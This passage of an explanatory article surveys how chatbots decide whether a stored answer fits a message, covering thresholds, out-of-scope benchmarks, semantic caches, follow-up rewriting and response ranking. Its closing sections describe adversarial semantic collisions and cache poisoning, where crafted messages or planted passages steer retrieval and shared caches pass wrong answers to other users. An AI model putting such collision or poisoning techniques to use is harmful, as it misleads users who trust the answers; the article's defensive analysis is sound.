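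Similarity scores also depend on how densely the stored questions cover a topic. Suppose a bank's chatbot stores 40 questions about mortgages and one about opening hours. Almost any new mortgage question will have a close neighbour, even if the chatbot has no answer to it, while "When do you shut on Saturdays?" may not have one, even though the answer is stored. A threshold that rejects the unsupported mortgage question could easily reject the Saturday question as well.

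A cosine is also not a probability. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the stored answer has an 80% chance of being right. To estimate that chance, developers need messages that people have labelled as correctly or incorrectly matched. They can then fit a curve such as

P(correct | s) = σ(γ(s − θ)),

where s is the similarity, θ is the score at which half the matches are right, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. With γ = 20 and θ = 0.8, a score of 0.8 means a 50% chance and 0.9 means 88%. With θ = 0.7, a score of 0.8 already means 88%.

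Even a well-fitted calibration curve becomes inaccurate when the share of out-of-scope messages changes. Suppose that 10% of in-scope questions and 10% of out-of-scope messages score between 0.80 and 0.85. With 900 in-scope questions and 100 out-of-scope messages, 90% of the matches in that range are right. With 700 and 300, only 70% are right, even though the model and knowledge base are the same.

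No threshold can prevent some errors, including several of the toy bot's. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) argues that if an invalid message scores at least as high as a valid one for the same stored question, every threshold that admits the valid message also admits the invalid one. For example, the toy bot scores "I need a library loan" above "I need a loan today please", and even a separate threshold for the loan question would not help, because both messages match that question. A perfect match can also fail if the stored answer is wrong, as in the paper's example of an entry that names the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain in the Alps.

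### CLINC150, a test with questions that have no answer

Most early test collections gave every message a valid label, so they could not measure whether a system declined when it should. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150 to fill this gap. It contains 22,500 messages that belong to 150 *intents*, or kinds of request, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, and another 1,200 that belong to none of them. An intent resembles a stored question together with all its rewordings.

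Crowd workers wrote the messages as if they were talking to an assistant. Some of the out-of-scope messages were meant for a supported intent but did not fit any. Others came from prompts about topics on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, and the team took at most four messages from each prompt to keep them varied. Only about 69% of the messages written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. The out-of-scope messages include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", requests a customer might well make to an assistant that handles calendars and text messages.

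Larson and colleagues tried three methods of detecting out-of-scope messages with several classifiers. The first adds out-of-scope as a 151st intent and trains on examples of it. The second treats a message as out-of-scope when the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold. The third uses one classifier to decide whether a message is in scope and another to choose the intent.

| Classifier and method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
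|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words classifier, threshold | 88.2% | 18.0% |
| BERT, extra intent with 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra intent with 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT, threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, two stages | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Rasa, extra intent with 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

With the threshold method, BERT, an early language model, mishandled about 171 of the 4,500 in-scope test messages and falsely matched 477 of the 1,000 out-of-scope ones to supported requests. Rasa, a platform for building chatbots, had the highest recall on out-of-scope messages in the study, but it still failed to recognize a third of them.

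The team chose each threshold with a validation set in which about 3% of the messages were out of scope, compared with 18% in the test set. This difference would favour low thresholds if the validation score counted every message equally. The method was also unstable. With a threshold, Rasa's recall fell from 31.2% to 1.0% when the team halved the training data for each intent.

### Confidence, distance and learned boundaries

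Later methods have mostly tried to find a better score than the classifier's highest probability. The trouble with that probability comes from *softmax*, the formula that turns the classifier's raw scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The probabilities always add up to 1 across the supported intents, so only the differences between the raw scores matter. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 give the first intent a probability of 0.91, and so do scores of −1, −4 and −4. In the second case, the message fits every intent badly, but it fits the first less badly than the others.

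Deep open classification (DOC) instead calculates a separate yes-or-no probability for each intent. The first intent then gets 0.98 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. The system declines to answer when every intent's probability falls below that intent's threshold.

*Distance and density methods* compare the message's embedding with the embeddings of the training messages. The local outlier factor (LOF), for example, flags a message as an outlier if the space around it is much less crowded than the space around its neighbours, even if one intent is clearly the nearest. This works only if the model places unsupported requests in sparse regions.

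*Boundary methods* draw a region around each intent and decline everything outside. ADB (adaptive decision boundary) learns a centre and a radius for each intent, so that a varied intent can have a larger region than a narrow one. In July 2026, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, gave each intent two smaller regions, because customers may phrase one request in quite different ways. They used MiniLM, a small embedding model with 22 million parameters, without further training. For each cluster of training messages, the program measures their distances from the centre and sets the radius to

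r = μ + λσ,

where μ is the mean distance, σ is the standard deviation, and λ controls the width. A new message is in scope if its distance divided by the radius is at most 1 for any cluster. If μ is 10, σ is 2 and λ is 0.5, the radius is 11, so a message at distance 12 is outside. With λ = 1 it is just inside.

Xu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on CLINC150. If the distances followed a bell curve, this radius would exclude about 31% of each cluster's own training messages, although some of those might fall inside another cluster. This may help explain why the method is good at rejecting out-of-scope messages but much worse at handling supported ones.

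### Training on invented and borrowed outliers

A classifier can also learn from examples of what to decline, but real ones are expensive to collect, as Larson and colleagues found. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, replaced them with two cheap substitutes. *Borrowed outliers* are sentences from unrelated public datasets, such as film reviews. *Synthetic outliers* exist only as embeddings, which the program makes by mixing two messages with different intents:

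h = θ × h₁ + (1 − θ) × h₂,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. A mixture of "raise my credit limit" and "close my account" lies somewhere between the two intents, in a region where the bot has no answer. The classifier then learns the K supported intents plus one class for all the outliers.

*Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach in a system called DETER. DETER joins a 512-number embedding from a general model to a 768-number embedding from a model adapted to unlabelled assistant messages. It trains a small network on the joined embeddings and both kinds of outlier, and also declines any message whose highest probability is below 0.7. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version with more tests.

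To compare such methods, researchers usually hide some of a dataset's intents during training and treat them as out of scope in the test. The measure is F1, which for out-of-scope detection combines recall R with precision P, the share of declined messages that really were out of scope:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table gives results when the system knows 75% of the intents. Banking77 contains messages from bank customers, and StackOverflow contains programming questions.

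| Method | Out-of-scope F1, CLINC150 | Out-of-scope F1, Banking77 | Out-of-scope F1, StackOverflow | Supported-intent F1, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 63.9 | 46.1 | 37.9 | 83.7 |
| DOC | 83.9 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 87.9 |
| LOF | 82.8 | 54.2 | 5.2 | 87.2 |
| DA-ADB, a refined ADB | 86.0 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Zhan and colleagues' outliers | 79.6 | 59.9 | 45.2 | 86.7 |
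| MiniLM clusters | 87.1 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 66.3 |
| DETER | 92.5 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| DROID | 92.5 | 91.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |

DETER and DROID are well ahead, but the comparison is probably unfair. In both papers, the tables of dataset sizes list messages from the hidden intents among the training outliers, and the unknown test messages come from those same intents. If the systems were trained on these messages, their training included other messages from the intents they were supposed to recognise as unknown. Zhan and colleagues explicitly kept the hidden intents out of training.

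The account of DROID's threshold is inconsistent too. Rashwan and colleagues write that they tuned it only on supported messages, choosing the value with the highest accuracy. But declining a supported message can never raise that accuracy, so this procedure would give no reason to set the threshold above zero. Elsewhere they describe a validation set that also included 221 borrowed outliers, which would explain the threshold of 0.7.

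Other figures in the table also need some caution. Xu and colleagues divided the datasets in their own way, yet nearly all their results for older methods match those in the DETER paper to the second decimal, so the older methods probably ran on different data from their own method. They also don't compare their method with DETER or DROID. Zhan and colleagues' method scored 86.3 on CLINC150 and 65.4 on StackOverflow in its original paper, well above the 79.6 and 45.2 in the later comparison.

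The share of out-of-scope messages affects F1 even when the detector stays the same. With 25% of the intents known, about 80% of the CLINC150 test set is out of scope, and DETER's F1 rises to 98.4. A hypothetical detector that declines 95% of out-of-scope messages and 10% of in-scope questions would score 96 on that test set. It would score 91 with 75% of the intents known, where about 41% of the test set is out of scope, and 67 on a chatbot's traffic if 10% of the messages were out of scope.

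### Distant topics and unsupported requests about the same product

An out-of-scope question can be *distant* from the stored questions or *close* to them. For a loan bot, a question about football is distant because its words and subject are different. If the company has no stored answer about pausing repayments, "Can I pause my repayments for a month?" is also out of scope, but it is close because it resembles several stored questions.

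In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the borrowed outliers represent distant messages, and the synthetic ones are meant to resemble close ones. With 75% of CLINC150's intents known, the F1 on unknown messages was 48.3 with borrowed outliers alone, 80.4 with synthetic outliers alone, and 86.3 with both. A developer who trains a bot to decline random sentences from the internet should therefore expect only limited help with unsupported requests that resemble supported ones.

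A method that works well on varied topics can also do poorly on similar ones. KNNCL groups messages by intent and then looks for outliers by density. With a quarter of the intents known, it had an F1 of 93.6 on CLINC150 but only 15.3 on StackOverflow. CLINC150 covers ten areas of life, while StackOverflow's 20 topics all concern programming and overlap considerably, so a question on an unknown topic may land among questions on a known one.

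A single score can hide this weakness. Zawbaa and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope messages to the tests for the other two datasets. These everyday requests make up roughly 60% of the out-of-scope messages in the Banking77 test with 75% of intents known. A detector that caught all of them but only half of the unsupported banking requests would still have a recall of about 80%. Developers should measure close and distant messages separately, especially since the close ones are more likely to produce an answer that a customer believes.

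### Language models as detectors

A large language model can classify a message without training on examples. The 2025 paper *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* describes a typical prompt, which lists the possible intents, defines an out-of-scope label, and includes the message and the earlier turns of the conversation.

Zaera and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 6,492 real messages to a deployed assistant with 42 intents. A small classifier first proposes three likely intents. Llama then reads their descriptions and either picks one or labels the message out of scope. When the researchers sent every message to the unmodified Llama model, its out-of-scope recall was 40.3% and its precision was 51.4%. Sending it more messages made the overall results worse, because the small classifier was often already right.

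Training the model on five messages per intent raised recall to 69.8%. To teach it to decline, the researchers paired each training message with three wrong intents and used "out of scope" as the correct label, so they needed no real out-of-scope messages. Accuracy on supported requests rose from 76.8% to 85.6%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the messages the system declined were supported requests.

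This design also depends on the shortlist. If the classifier leaves out the right intent, the language model can't choose it and should decline, even though the bot has an answer. The researchers blame the classifier for the system handling only 55.7% of supported messages correctly on Powerplay11. A rival method that used a 7-billion-parameter model handled only 41.1% correctly there but reached 95.0% out-of-scope recall. Its overall score was still higher, 0.739 compared with 0.710, because most of the test messages were out of scope.

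Larger models from 2024 did not clearly solve the problem. Averaged over three public collections of chatbot messages, including Powerplay11, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.745 and Mistral Large 0.738, while the best version of Zaera and colleagues' system scored 0.761. Current models are much stronger and may do considerably better. But a model needs an accurate description of what the company's assistant covers to decline correctly, so vague or outdated intent descriptions would probably still cause errors.

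### Innocent false matches in semantic caches

Semantic caches require the same decision, but they add an entry with every new answer instead of relying on a list that people wrote. They can return the wrong answer even without an attacker, when an ordinary customer's question merely resembles an earlier one.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured how often this happens by replaying public collections of queries. They did not use logs from live caches, so the rates may differ in a real service. They set an *error budget*, the maximum share of all queries that the cache may answer wrongly. The table shows how many queries each rule answered from the cache with a budget of 1%. The last column gives the highest error rate in any run, as a multiple of the budget, across five collections and budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

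| Rule | Chat prompts answered from the cache | Web searches answered from the cache | Worst error ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 65.6% | 23.2% | 10.3 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 32.3% | 8.6% | 5.2 |
| vCache (a curve for each entry) | 16.4% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Surplus (shared evidence) | 25.5% | 6.9% | 0.8 |

A fixed threshold does not change with the budget, so its worst ratio must come from the smallest budget, 0.5%. The cache with a threshold of 0.97 therefore answered about 5.2% of all queries wrongly in its worst run. The cache itself answered at most about two thirds of the queries, so at least about 8% of its answers were wrong in that run. Even with a threshold of 0.99, it answered about 2.6% of queries wrongly in its worst run.

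Good matches can score much lower than that. A human reviewer approved reusing the answer to "best workout routine to lose weight" for "best workout plan for weight loss", though the two queries had a similarity of only 0.89. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) also reports that the scores of correct and incorrect candidates overlap heavily and that the best threshold varies widely between embedding models.

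In the web searches too, an earlier answer was more often suitable for longer queries and for questions with many versions in the collection. It was suitable for 76% of queries with eight or more words, but for only 57% of five-word queries. When the collection contained at least 20 versions of the same question, an earlier answer was suitable 96% of the time. About 30% of the searches had no other version, so any cached answer would have been wrong.

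### Thresholds for individual entries

*vCache* learns a separate curve for each stored answer, using the formula for P(correct | s) given earlier. Whenever the cache calls the language model, it can compare the new answer with the stored one and record whether reuse would have been correct. From these records it calculates a cautious estimate w of the chance that the stored answer is wrong at a given similarity. With an error budget of δ, it reuses the answer with probability δ/w, or always if w is no higher than δ. The chance of giving a wrong answer is then at most

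(δ/w) × w = δ.

If the allowed error rate is 1% and a cached answer has an estimated 5% chance of being wrong, the cache reuses the answer one time in five and calls the model the other four times. The guarantee holds if the fitted curve has the right shape and the mix of queries stays the same.

The drawback is that vCache reuses few answers. It needs at least four labelled comparisons for an entry before it can reuse that entry's answer, and in Cui and colleagues' tests, 33% to 64% of its decisions involved entries with fewer. It made only 12% to 55% of the errors its limit allowed. *MVR-cache* (2026) keeps the same decision rule but represents each text with several vectors, and reports much higher reuse within the same error limit. In Cui and colleagues' test on web searches, however, reuse rose only from 3.01% to 3.17% of queries.

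Cui and colleagues' system, Surplus, shares evidence among rewordings of the same question and spreads the error budget over the whole stream of queries. As a check, it also sends the language model a random sample of the queries it could answer from the cache. If it checks 5% of them and finds three wrong answers, it estimates that it gave about 57 wrong answers among the other 95%. When the estimated errors exceed the budget, it becomes stricter. Surplus stayed within budget in all 15 combinations of collection and budget, while vCache exceeded it in one. The paper proves only that the estimate is right on average, so the evidence that Surplus stays within budget comes from these tests.

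Continued checking matters because calibration can fail badly when the queries change. One method in the comparison calibrated its threshold on the first 10% of queries and never updated it. When the queries were sorted by topic, so that later ones differed from those used for calibration, the error reached 11 to 13 times the 1% budget. A company could run into the same problem if it calibrates its chatbot and later launches a new product.

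The guarantees also depend on what counts as correct. vCache limits how often a stored answer disagrees with the language model's new answer, and both can be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a similar cache on tasks that the model got right only 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong. The labels in Cui and colleagues' web-search test were more lenient than human reviewers, who might have found more errors.

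A chatbot with stored questions could also use separate curves, but it usually has no fresh model answer for comparison, so people would have to label the matches. Labelling 20 messages for each of just 50 stored questions would take 1,000 judgements, and every change of embedding model would require more. Separate curves also leave the toy bot's two loan requests in the wrong order, so if both kinds are common, a bot set to avoid wrong answers will decline most of them or ask customers which loan they mean.

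## Follow-up questions and replies that only resemble the conversation

People often leave out what they have already said when they ask a chatbot a follow-up question. "And for my wife?" is clear if the customer has just asked about travel insurance. On its own, its only useful search word is "wife", and it doesn't mention insurance.

### One dialogue, three designs

Suppose an insurer runs a version of the toy bot with three stored questions. A customer asks "Does travel insurance cover skiing?", the bot replies "Yes, travel insurance does cover skiing", and the customer writes "And for my wife?" The bot should match this to the stored question "Does travel insurance cover my wife", because its answer explains cover for partners, including winter sports.

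The bot can search with the last message only, with the whole conversation, or with a stand-alone question that a language model writes from the conversation. In this example, the stand-alone question is "Does travel insurance cover skiing for my wife". The table shows the cosine similarities, with each word counted as often as it occurs.

| The bot searches with | "Does travel insurance cover skiing" | "Does travel insurance cover my wife" | "Can I get a card for my wife" |
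|---|---|---|---|
| Last message | 0 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Whole conversation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten question | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

If the bot searches with only the last message, the question about insurance cards ranks first because both contain "for". No score reaches the threshold of 0.8, so the bot sends the message to the fallback generator. Without a threshold, it would explain how to order a card.

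When the bot uses the whole conversation, the skiing question scores highest and the customer gets the same answer again. Leaving out the bot's reply would fix this dialogue, since the right question would then score 0.82 and the skiing question 0.75. But if the customer had also asked "Does travel insurance cover skiing abroad?", the scores would go back to 0.89 for the skiing question and 0.82 for the right one. Average pooling has the same weakness, because a word from an old message counts as much as one from the newest.

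Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) found in *MTRAG* that searching with the full conversation, or even a few turns of it, consistently worked worse than searching with the last message, and often retrieved the same passages repeatedly. Some newer designs try to select the relevant parts of the history instead. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) gives the example of DH-RAG, which retrieves earlier turns rather than treating them all as equally relevant.

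The rewritten question is the only one of the three that gets the right answer, but that depends on how the model rewrites it. If the model drops skiing and writes "Does travel insurance cover my wife", the score rises to 1, so a threshold can't detect the omission. If the customer had asked about insurance cards earlier, the model might write "Can I get a card for my wife", which would perfectly match the wrong question.

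### How much rewriting improves the search

MTRAG is a benchmark of 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns. Annotators wrote them by talking to a working RAG system and correcting its passages and answers as they went. The conversations cover Wikipedia articles, posts from a financial forum, government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation.

To rewrite users' messages, Katsis and colleagues gave a language model the conversation and asked whether the last message could be understood on its own. If not, the model had to reword it as little as possible, without introducing new terms. In one example, a user asks who runs Apple and then writes "its address?", which the model turns into a question about the address of Apple Inc.

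*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) followed this with 666 harder test questions, each from a different conversation. It also added web pages from banks and telecommunications companies, which makes the benchmark more representative of company chatbots. The table shows recall in the first five results. Elser is a *learned sparse retriever*, a neural model that weights individual words, including related words that the text doesn't contain.

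| Retriever | MTRAG, last message | MTRAG, rewritten | MTRAG-UN, last message | MTRAG-UN, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| BGE-base 1.5 (dense) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Granite R2 (dense) | – | – | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Elser (learned sparse) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Rewriting helped every retriever. The gains were larger on MTRAG-UN, probably in part because 46% of its answerable questions depend on earlier turns, compared with about 15% in MTRAG. Elser's lead is less certain, since the annotators started from passages Elser had found and may have missed good ones it hadn't found.

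The benefit also varied by subject. On the cloud documentation in MTRAG, Elser's recall was 0.48 with the last message and 0.47 with the rewritten question. On MTRAG-UN, rewriting raised its recall from 0.39 to 0.52 for questions that depend on earlier turns, and from 0.40 to 0.46 for those that don't. Oddly, the two groups scored almost the same before rewriting. This may be partly because a message can depend on the conversation and still contain enough topic words for a search.

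Even with rewriting, Elser's recall on MTRAG fell from 0.89 on the first turn to 0.47 on later ones. Missing context can't explain most of this drop, because later questions that stood alone scored only 0.48, compared with 0.42 for those that didn't. The way the annotators made the conversations may matter more. They started with seed questions taken from existing question sets or written for chosen documents, and then had to ask varied questions that needed different passages. The drop therefore probably overstates the effect of conversation length.

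Neither benchmark gives separate scores for questions that change the topic. MTRAG conversations need 16.9 different relevant passages on average, so a system can't keep reusing its first results. However, a new passage may still be about the same topic.

The new company pages were harder to retrieve than the rest. With Elser, recall was 0.32 for banking and 0.39 for telecommunications, against an average of 0.52 for the other subjects. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that several companies have nearly identical pages, such as those about checking accounts. A rewriter that leaves out the bank's name would make these pages even harder to tell apart.

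### Better rewriters and their mistakes

The SemEval-2026 Task 8 competition used MTRAG for development and new conversations for the final test. Meng and Ilvovsky (2026) placed third of 38 teams in retrieval, and their paper, *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, reports the effect of each step of their system on the development data.

| Step, added to those above unless it replaces the query | nDCG@5 |
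|---|---|
| Dense search with the last message | 0.351 |
| The organisers' rewritten question instead | 0.394 |
| A question rewritten by GPT-5.2 instead | 0.414 |
| The last message and the GPT-5.2 question together | 0.415 |
| A learned sparse search, merged by RRF | 0.467 |
| A cross-encoder and adjusted scores | 0.490 |

Rewriting raised the score by 18%, and a third of that gain came from using a better rewriter. Adding sparse search helped almost as much. Meng and Ilvovsky tuned their settings on the same questions they used for testing, so the gains, especially from the later steps, may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

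Rewriting can also lose information. Meng and Ilvovsky suggest that it may compress a message too much or bias it towards the rewriter's interpretation. Keeping the customer's original words alongside the rewrite is an easy precaution. It made almost no difference to their search, but it raised the combined score of the final answers from 0.581 to 0.592.

Rewriting the user's message as a list of keywords, or adding an imagined answer to it, made one team's search worse by distorting the intent and giving rare terms too much weight. The effect may depend on the rest of the system, since the two best teams in the part that tested search and answering together used imagined answers alongside several other queries.

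Another precaution is to rewrite the question in several ways, so that a single wrong interpretation does less damage. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sent five different rewrites to one sparse retriever and merged the results, which worked better than sending queries to several different retrievers. The system won the retrieval part of the task with an nDCG@5 of 0.578, compared with 0.480 for the organisers' strongest baseline. How often a rewrite changes the meaning of a question was not measured in any of these experiments, and a company would need to know that before relying on one.

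It is also unclear how quickly search gets worse in long conversations. Meng and Ilvovsky found that their failures were concentrated after the fifth turn. Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, who came second, saw no clear decline in their search results as conversations grew longer (*uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, 2026). They used GPT-4.1 as the rewriter and a different retriever, so the decline may depend on the system.

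### Replies that share the conversation's words

Some chatbots compare the conversation with stored replies rather than stored questions. In *response selection*, a model takes the conversation C and a stored reply r together as input and calculates a score s(C, r) for how well the reply fits. The bot sends the reply with the highest score. The last message doesn't need to be rewritten, because the model's input includes the earlier turns.

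These models have this weakness because developers usually trained them with real replies as correct examples and random replies from other conversations as wrong ones. A random reply is usually about something else, so a model can do well just by checking whether the reply shares the conversation's subject. Shalyminov and colleagues' ranker, trained against random utterances, had the same weakness.

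*Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) examines wrong replies that stay on the subject. If someone asks what you are going to do on Monday, a reply about what you celebrated yesterday is related but doesn't answer the question. Other replies name the wrong person, contradict the conversation, or would make sense only if the other speaker said them.

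One test used DailyDialog++, a collection of everyday conversations with fitting replies, random replies, and wrong replies that people wrote to share content with the conversation. A BERT model trained with random replies as its wrong examples classified 89.3% of replies correctly when the wrong ones were random, but only 77.8% when people had written them.

Gupta and colleagues then created misleading replies automatically for training:

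- *Mask-and-fill* blanks out parts of a fitting reply or another related sentence. A language model fills the gaps as if the sentence belonged to an unrelated conversation, so a guest who enjoyed a hotel might now have enjoyed a marriage.
- *Keyword-guided generation* takes words from the conversation and writes a reply to an unrelated conversation that uses them. When someone asks how long it took to get a license, it might produce a sentence about bringing a license and other documents.

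Training on mask-and-fill replies raised accuracy on the misleading test from 77.8% to 87.5%, and training on human-written ones raised it to 91.2%. Accuracy on random replies fell by about one point in both cases. The paper's ranking results for BERT are less reliable than these accuracies, because the reported share of cases where the right reply ranks first is higher than the mean reciprocal rank, which is impossible if both measures have their usual meaning.

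A year later, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, had GPT-3 write the misleading replies by giving it a few human-written examples and a new conversation. The table shows how often a BERT model ranked the correct reply first. PersonaChat is a set of conversations between people playing invented characters.

| Wrong replies used in training | DailyDialog++, random test | DailyDialog++, misleading test | PersonaChat, random test | PersonaChat, misleading test |
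|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 86.5% | 67.4% | 81.5% | 31.6% |
| With GPT-3's replies | 86.7% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 68.4% |
| With human-written replies | 87.0% | 95.4% | – | – |

The misleading reply in the PersonaChat test was a sentence copied from the conversation. A model that ranks replies by shared content will rank a copy highly, and the ordinary model failed to put the right reply first in more than two thirds of cases. This failure resembles the insurer's bot repeating its skiing answer, although the cause here is the model's training rather than the choice of query.

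The near-complete recovery on DailyDialog++ may overstate the benefit of the training, because GPT-3's examples came from the same collection as the test. The PersonaChat result is better evidence that the training transfers, but the training also lowered the score on random replies by four points. The method needs little human work, though. The score on the misleading DailyDialog++ test stayed at about 94% with only nine example conversations instead of 9,259.

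Training against misleading replies doesn't solve the opposite problem, where models give low scores to good replies that share few words with the question. Gupta and colleagues found that all their models did this with replies such as "It is supposed to rain this week" after an invitation to a concert, which a person understands as a likely refusal.

### What current rerankers add

BERT models from 2021 and 2022 are a poor guide to what a chatbot can do in 2026. Current systems more often use *rerankers* to re-sort passages than to choose finished replies. In Lupart and colleagues' system, search alone scored an nDCG@5 of 0.484 on the competition's test questions. Re-sorting the results with Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a reranker built on a large language model, raised the score to 0.548.

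They then asked GPT-4.1 to re-sort the top 20 passages after reading the whole conversation, in case the rewritten question had lost something. This raised nDCG@1, which depends only on the first result, from 0.512 to 0.533 but left nDCG@5 unchanged. The improvement could be worthwhile for a chatbot that returns a single stored answer, but a RAG system that passes five passages to its generator would probably gain less.

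These results don't show how well the rerankers reject passages that share the conversation's words but don't answer the user, because the competition didn't score such passages separately. The negation test described earlier is closer to the experiments with misleading replies, because its right and wrong passages are also very similar to each other. Newer language models did far better on it than early retrievers, but even the best got some pairs wrong.

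*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a newer form of choosing among finished replies. Seven language models write replies under two sets of instructions, and GPT-4o-mini picks one. The system won the part of the competition in which teams received the correct passages, scoring 0.783 compared with 0.639 for the best baseline. It also did better than any of its models alone. The overall score doesn't show how often GPT-4o-mini chose a reply that merely resembled the conversation.

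### Answers in later turns and follow-ups without an answer

Later turns can also be harder for the model that writes the answer. Katsis and colleagues tested this by giving language models from 2024 the correct passages, to rule out search errors. In the table, *faithfulness* measures how well the passages support the answer, and *quality* is the median rating from four language models that compare the answer with a human-edited one. Both run from 0 to 1. Three of the four judges, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x22B, are also in the table, so they rated their own answers too. The last column shows how often the model gave an "I don't know" response when the knowledge base had no answer.

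| Model | Faithfulness, first turn | Faithfulness, later turns | Quality, first turn | Quality, later turns | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0% |

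Faithfulness fell in later turns for every model, while the quality rating hardly changed. A company that checks only whether answers look good could miss this drop. The figures for unanswerable questions come from just 55 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did best on them partly because it said "I don't know" too often in general.

Newer models are better at declining questions that have no answer. On MTRAG-UN, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models frequently did so, whereas no model in the earlier benchmark had handled such questions well. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest quality rating, 0.76 when given the correct passages and 0.65 when given retrieved ones.

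Whether systems declined unanswerable questions still had a large effect on the competition results. Lupart and colleagues came second in retrieval but only 20th of 29 in the combined search and answering task, mainly because they hadn't designed their system to recognise unanswerable questions. The system's official score was 0.487, but the same answers scored 0.562 without the check for proper refusals. Athanasiou and colleagues also conclude that judging whether a question has an answer limited their full system more than finding passages did. Scores also have a practical ceiling, since human-edited answers scored only 0.81 in the example ranking on IBM's *MTRAGEval* page.

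Ambiguous follow-ups remain difficult. If a customer has asked about both a bank transfer and a new card, "How long does it take?" could refer to either, and the bot should ask which one. Rosenthal and colleagues found that all the models they tested did poorly on such questions because they tended to pick a plausible meaning and answer it. Rewriting can make this worse by turning the message into "How long does a bank transfer take?" The search then gets a clear question, and a generator given only the rewritten version can't detect that the original was ambiguous.

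Corrections were also harder than ordinary follow-ups. In an example from Katsis and colleagues, a user types the name of a programming tool, gets a definition, and replies "No, I meant, how do I set it up." The rewriter has to keep the tool's name and drop the request for a definition, even though the definition makes up most of the conversation so far.

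## Messages crafted to match an unrelated stored question

If a chatbot returns a stored answer whenever the similarity is at least τ, someone can get a particular answer without asking the stored question by writing any message that scores high enough. Copying a few words from the stored question is enough to do this with the toy bot. If the bot compares embeddings, the message must produce an *embedding collision*, in which two texts with different meanings have nearly the same embedding.

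Collisions are possible because an embedding model is trained on only a tiny part of what people could type. It learns to place ordinary sentences near others with similar meanings, but nothing in the training ensures that the embedding of a strange string of words lies far from every stored question. The threshold makes collisions more likely because it lets a whole region of embeddings match each stored question, rather than a single point.

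### Semantic collisions

The idea is older than current chatbots. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) generated texts that were unrelated to a given input but that language models of the time scored as similar to it. A collision changes the meaning while keeping the model's output the same, which they describe as the reverse of an *adversarial example*, a better-known weakness in which a tiny change to an input alters the output but not the meaning.

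On duplicate questions from Quora, the model judged the unrelated texts to be paraphrases with an average confidence of 97%. When asked to pick the best reply in a conversation, the model ranked the crafted reply first 99% of the time if the reply could be nonsense, and 86% of the time if it had to read naturally. Inserting crafted texts into irrelevant documents moved those documents from a median rank of 1,000 to about 10. The same method could raise the rank of passages planted in a knowledge base.

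Song and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and left attacks without such access to later work. Their definition covers both models that compare two embeddings and cross-encoders, which read both texts together, so a cross-encoder's design alone does not make it safe.

Such a message does limited damage in an older chatbot, where the company's staff write the stored questions and answers. The customer who sends it gets a wrong answer and might use it to embarrass the company, but other customers' answers don't change.

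### How semantic caches let one user affect another

A semantic cache applies the same threshold rule to entries that its users create. Whenever the language model writes a new answer, the cache stores it with the user's query and uses the query's embedding as the *key* for later matches.

*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely this design has spread. GPTCache, the largest open-source version, keeps 1,000 entries by default, and AWS, Azure and Alibaba offer semantic caching to companies that run language-model services. Most of these systems use a threshold of 0.8, the same as the telemarketing bot, while AWS uses 0.75. These systems save the most when many users share one cache, because a single user rarely asks nearly the same thing twice.

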